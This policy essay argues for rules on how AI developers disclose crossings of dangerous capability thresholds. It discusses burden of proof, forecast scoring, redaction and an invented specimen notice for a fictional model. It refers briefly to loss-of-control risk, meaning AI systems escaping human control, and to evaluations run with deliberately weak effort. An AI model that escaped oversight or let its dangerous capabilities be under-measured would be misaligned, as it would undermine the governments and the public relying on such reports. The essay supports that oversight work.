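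In *Policymakers Should Use the SETI Model to Prepare for AI Doomsday Scenarios*, Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposes a separate SAGI Institute, for "Search for Artificial General Intelligence". Its researchers would seek agreement on the signs and levels of AGI, how to test for it, and what to do after finding it. Companies and universities could voluntarily submit their results, and whistleblowers could report hidden results.

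The best feature of this plan is that the people who designed the tests would have no model to sell. But Castro based it on SETI because he regarded dangerous AI, like an alien invasion, as hypothetical, and he wrote that the models of the day were not the ones provoking existential fears. Developers have since restricted and delayed models for safety reasons. An institute that waited for AGI would miss the narrower abilities that worry those developers, so it would do better to use capability thresholds. It would also need a right to access models, because under Castro's plan it would depend on volunteers.

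METR puts more weight on informing the public, and has proposed ways for it to learn more about loss-of-control risk, the danger of AI systems escaping human control. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises a METR framework under which developers would share more about how they train models and what those models can do, including unreleased ones. Developers could share some of this only with governments, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary.

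Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November 2026, combines several of these ideas. According to Stanton, a developer would have to assess the risk whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or testers they license would check for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.

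Amodei's other two principles concern speed. A much more capable model might have to wait before helping to improve its successors, and the law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. As Stanton and Lotz report them, the principles include no deadline or standard of evidence for telling anyone that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

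### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving its established companies. Sacks has repeatedly accused Anthropic of seeking it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reports that Sacks attacked the company's co-founder Jack Clark for a strategy "based on fear-mongering". In March 2026, according to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026), Sacks objected to a "permissioning regime" in which companies would have to ask the federal government before releasing a model. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that he had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences. Amodei's November outline came later, but the same objection applies to the power it would give the government to block releases.

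The worry applies whatever anyone's motives are. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, which startups and open-source developers would find much harder. Amodei answered, also in Fortune, that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the frontier companies.

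That answer holds for parts of his outline. A waiting period for much more capable models would fall first on the company in the lead and give its rivals time to catch up. A limit on the speed of the whole industry could instead preserve the leader's advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had pointed out in September that the leader was Anthropic. Compulsory licences would also be hard on newcomers. But Sacks's objection is weakest against a duty to report crossing a threshold. This duty would add little work if it applied only to developers of the largest models, as California's incident rules do, because those developers already run the tests.

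### What a capability leaves out

Officials need to know more than what a model can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may find new drugs faster, for example, but patients would still have to wait for clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's dangers and want it to become central.

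A notice should therefore explain who could use a capability, what else they would need and how long it might take them. The time users need is a weaker reason to delay the notice, because some face fewer obstacles than others. A hospital has to retrain staff and rewrite procedures before AI changes much, but a criminal with a stolen model doesn't need colleagues to agree, and a lab that automates its research has to reorganise only itself.

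Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended work. When they tested whether AI agents could conduct open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. A lab making a claim about automated research should report results for both types of work, since METR's estimate for Anthropic covered only well-specified tasks.

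### The burden of proof

Suppose again that a developer starts with a 30 per cent probability that its model has crossed a threshold, and that its tests are right 80 per cent of the time. If a rule counts the threshold as crossed only when the developer is 95 per cent sure that it was, the developer needs three independent positive results to show a crossing. If the rule counts the threshold as crossed unless the developer is 95 per cent sure that it wasn't, the developer needs two independent negative results to rule one out. With only one test, the developer can't meet either standard, so whoever bears the burden of proof loses whatever the result.

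The burden of proof should fall on the developer, because it holds the model, the records and the staff who understand them. If officials had to prove that a model had crossed a threshold, the developer could keep them from doing so by running few tests and sharing little of what it found. Newman and colleagues make a comparison with medicines that supports this, since a drug company has to show that its product is safe. They also recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for uncertainty.

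But a developer may be unable to prove safety even when its model is safe. Anthropic found it harder with each new generation of models to show that they were below its thresholds. If developers must pause when they can't prove safety, the rule effectively bans better models. If there is no penalty, every release comes with the statement that danger "cannot be ruled out", and officials learn to ignore that warning.

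The burden of proof should depend on the consequences of the decision. A developer that can't show its model is below the threshold should have to add safeguards and notify the government. Someone who announces that a model has crossed the threshold should have to show that it has. Blocking a release is more drastic than either, so the developer should have to produce its evidence, and the government should then have to give reasons that a court can review.

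### Crossings that a company expects

Anthropic based its November determination on what it expected, and Google had done the same in an earlier warning. Newman and colleagues quote Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the company found it "possible" that revisions "in the next few months" could reach a critical capability level. Google said it had sped up its work on safeguards as a result. The disclosure was useful, but no later event could have proved the warning wrong.

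Expected crossings should count as a reason to prepare and to notify, provided the developer calls them forecasts and attaches a date and a probability. Outsiders could then score them. In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a method that forecasters still use. In its simplest form it is

*score = (p − o)²*

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose a developer makes ten forecasts at 80 per cent. If eight come true, its average score is 0.16. If only five do, its average is 0.34, and readers would have done better to ignore it.

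Forecasts of when models will cross capability thresholds build a track record slowly, because no developer will forecast ten crossings in a year, and the developer may itself judge whether each one happened. It could also forecast its next model's scores on tests that outsiders run, which would build a record faster and leave less to argue about.

### One standard or three

Under the action-threshold rule, the probability of danger that justifies a step depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Those consequences differ greatly between safeguards, a confidential notice and a public announcement, so one threshold can't suit all three. A 90 per cent threshold would trigger safeguards far too late, while with a 5 per cent threshold as many as 19 in 20 public claims of danger could be false.

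For example, a developer might add safeguards when the probability of a crossing reaches 5 per cent, notify the government at 10 per cent and announce a crossing at 90 per cent. Sending a notice takes less effort than running safeguards, which would justify notifying the government below 5 per cent, but officials have limited time and would miss serious notices among dozens of trivial ones. The figure for announcements is high because the developer can publish its probability without claiming a crossing, so the public loses little by waiting for the stronger claim.

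Separate standards would also let a company send a notice at 60 per cent, say nothing publicly and leave customers to assume the model was safe. The company should therefore have to publish its estimate within a fixed time of the notice, and in any case before selling the model.

### Who may redact

METR could tell readers when Anthropic's redactions affected its November findings. This is a reasonable minimum, but it lets Anthropic alone decide what is too sensitive to publish. Some redaction is unavoidable. Cotra concedes that METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods without giving the prompts or code.

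A better rule would make the developer give a reason for each redaction: that the passage would help attackers, speed up other developers, reveal a trade secret or invade someone's privacy. An official with access to the full text would settle disputes, much as a judge inspects confidential documents in private. A trade secret should get the least protection when the conclusion depends on it. Nobody should be able to redact the threshold, the probability or an outside evaluator's disagreement.

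The official may have something to hide too, such as an earlier warning that the government ignored. The evaluator should therefore keep its right to object publicly to a removal.

### A specimen notice

The company, model, figures and deadlines in this notice are invented to illustrate how these rules could work. The notice goes to a government office, and a shorter version goes to the public a month later.

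| Element | Specimen entry | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Candidate crossing by Tern 4, an unreleased model from Larkspur AI. Larkspur sent this notice on 2 March 2027, within 24 hours of putting the probability above 10 per cent. | SETI's distinction between a candidate and a detection; the 24-hour limit in outbreak reporting |
| Threshold | The model at least doubles the share of science graduates who complete a harmless stand-in for making a known biological weapon, compared with AI models from 2023. Larkspur set this on 1 June 2026. | AI safety frameworks; SETI's practice of fixing filters before a search |
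| Test results | 18 of 60 graduates finished with Tern 4 and 8 of 60 with a 2023 model. The success rate was 2.25 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 4.8). | AI trials with a comparison group |
| Probability of a crossing | Larkspur: 55 per cent. Outside evaluator: 40 per cent. | SETI's revised Rio Scale, which asks for an outside team's score |
| Elicitation | Testers removed the safeguards, trained the participants for two days and gave the model further training on correct examples. Ten times more computing power brought no further gain on written tests. | AI testing |
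| Outside check | A government institute repeated the written tests and re-marked the laboratory work from recordings. It did not repeat the trial. | Reference laboratories in outbreaks |
| Withheld matter | From the public: the laboratory protocol (would help attackers) and the training method (trade secret). The institute has seen both, and its estimate does not depend on the training method. | AI risk reports with marked redactions |
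| Actions taken | Larkspur has limited access to 30 staff, switched on filters and extra security, and postponed release. | Outbreak notifications, which must include the health measures a state has taken |
| Next update | 1 April 2027, with a public summary the same day. | WHO's outbreak bulletins |
| Withdrawal | A trial with 600 people reports by 1 September 2027. Larkspur will withdraw the notice if both estimates fall below 10 per cent and announce a crossing if both pass 90. The notice lapses on 1 December unless Larkspur or the institute renews it. | SETI's duty to correct; WHO's temporary recommendations, which expire after three months |

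The probabilities come partly from the trial and partly from judgement. Someone with no prior opinion who saw only the trial would put the chance that Tern 4 at least doubled the success rate at about 62 per cent. Larkspur lowered this to 55 because its previous model had fallen well short. The institute lowered it to 40 because the volunteers had good equipment and a supervisor, and an attacker might have neither.

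Under the illustrative standards, Larkspur must protect Tern 4 and notify the government, but it must not announce that the model has crossed the threshold. In its public summary, Larkspur would report that it can't tell whether the model has crossed, that the chance is about even, and that it is treating the model as if it had. A headline that the model can make biological weapons would go well beyond the evidence.

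The larger trial may not settle the matter. If it produced the same success rates, the trial-based probability would rise only from 62 to about 75 per cent, because the measured effect is so close to the threshold. Larkspur would still have a candidate in September. Because the warning has an expiry date, someone will have to decide whether to keep it open if it is still unresolved.

### Four objections

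A notice system that reports 50-50 chances will produce many false alarms, and people may stop listening. Research on tornado warnings suggests that this can happen but doesn't have to. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false alarms. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States and reported in 2019 that the local false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action.

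The best reply to this objection is an experiment that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn published in 2015. Volunteers used forecasts to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference, but giving the probability of freezing led people to follow the advice more often and make better decisions. That supports putting a probability in the notice. But the volunteers soon learned whether the road had frozen, as residents learn whether a tornado came. Officials may never learn whether Tern 4 was dangerous, so they can't judge from experience how far to trust the next notice.

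Disclosure also helps rivals and attackers. Writing separate versions for the government, the evaluator and the public removes most of this risk, since a lab can report a probability and a confidence interval without giving instructions. But the news that something is possible is useful to them too. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work. A competitor that learns the pace of research has doubled, or a terrorist who learns that a model can help, knows where to put effort. The only protection is to delay disclosure, which also keeps the warning from people who could use it.

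Penalties can discourage developers from looking for dangers, a problem METR acknowledged in its transparency framework, according to PulseAugur. The remedy is to punish a failure to test or report, and never the finding itself. Similarly, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots since the 1970s, and the American aviation regulator normally imposes no penalty for an unintentional breach that the pilot reported within ten days. Amodei's proposal would also help, because the start of training would trigger a risk assessment whether or not anyone suspected a danger.

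However, a law can't easily make testers try hard. A company could run every required test on time but use weak instructions and a small computing budget. An embedded evaluator might notice, but only with enough access and staff. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without these, or if companies give the findings little weight.

The remaining objection is that claims of danger sell products. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was calling for a slowdown while preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Albergotti, who has covered technology companies for many years, judged that Amodei and Clark weren't faking their fears. But a sincere claim can still be false, and outsiders can't measure sincerity. A claim is more credible if the company has given something up. Lotz reports that Anthropic put off training its next model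 by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which Amodei called "very substantial" in such a close race. Even then, outsiders have to take the company's word that it would otherwise have been ready to start.

A rule can make false claims risky by requiring figures that others will check, but it can't stop a company from profiting from a true one. If Tern 4 were powerful enough to be dangerous, Larkspur's notice would be accurate and might still attract investors.

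### Whether anyone acts

Leaders may not act on a good warning. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that in the best-known intelligence failures, the leaders who received the analysis made the worst mistakes more often than the people who collected or analysed the information. Leaders also have little political reason to prepare. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American spending on natural disasters with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although they estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

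GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) gives examples of governments that acted only after the event. The US Defense Department's research agency set up the first computer emergency team only after a graduate student's self-copying program disabled about a tenth of the early internet in 1988. Scientists had broadly agreed that it was too soon to edit the genes of human embryos intended for birth, but China made it a crime only after a researcher announced the birth of edited babies in 2018. These are selected cases, and people remember disasters more readily than successful precautions.

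Early warnings sometimes work. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most such sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The ban was cheap because manufacturers had other propellants. Officials also knew exactly what to ban, while most statements about AI risk are less specific.

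Congress may soon consider legislation of the kind Amodei outlined, since the Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Stanton quotes one professor of public affairs who expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation, and another academic who thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. Developers could adopt a notice like Larkspur's without a new law, and governments could agree in advance how to respond. At 10 per cent, for example, health officials might check their stocks of treatments. At 50 they might ask companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers more carefully, and at 90 they might consider blocking the release. Governments could rehearse these steps in drills, as Wasil and colleagues suggest.
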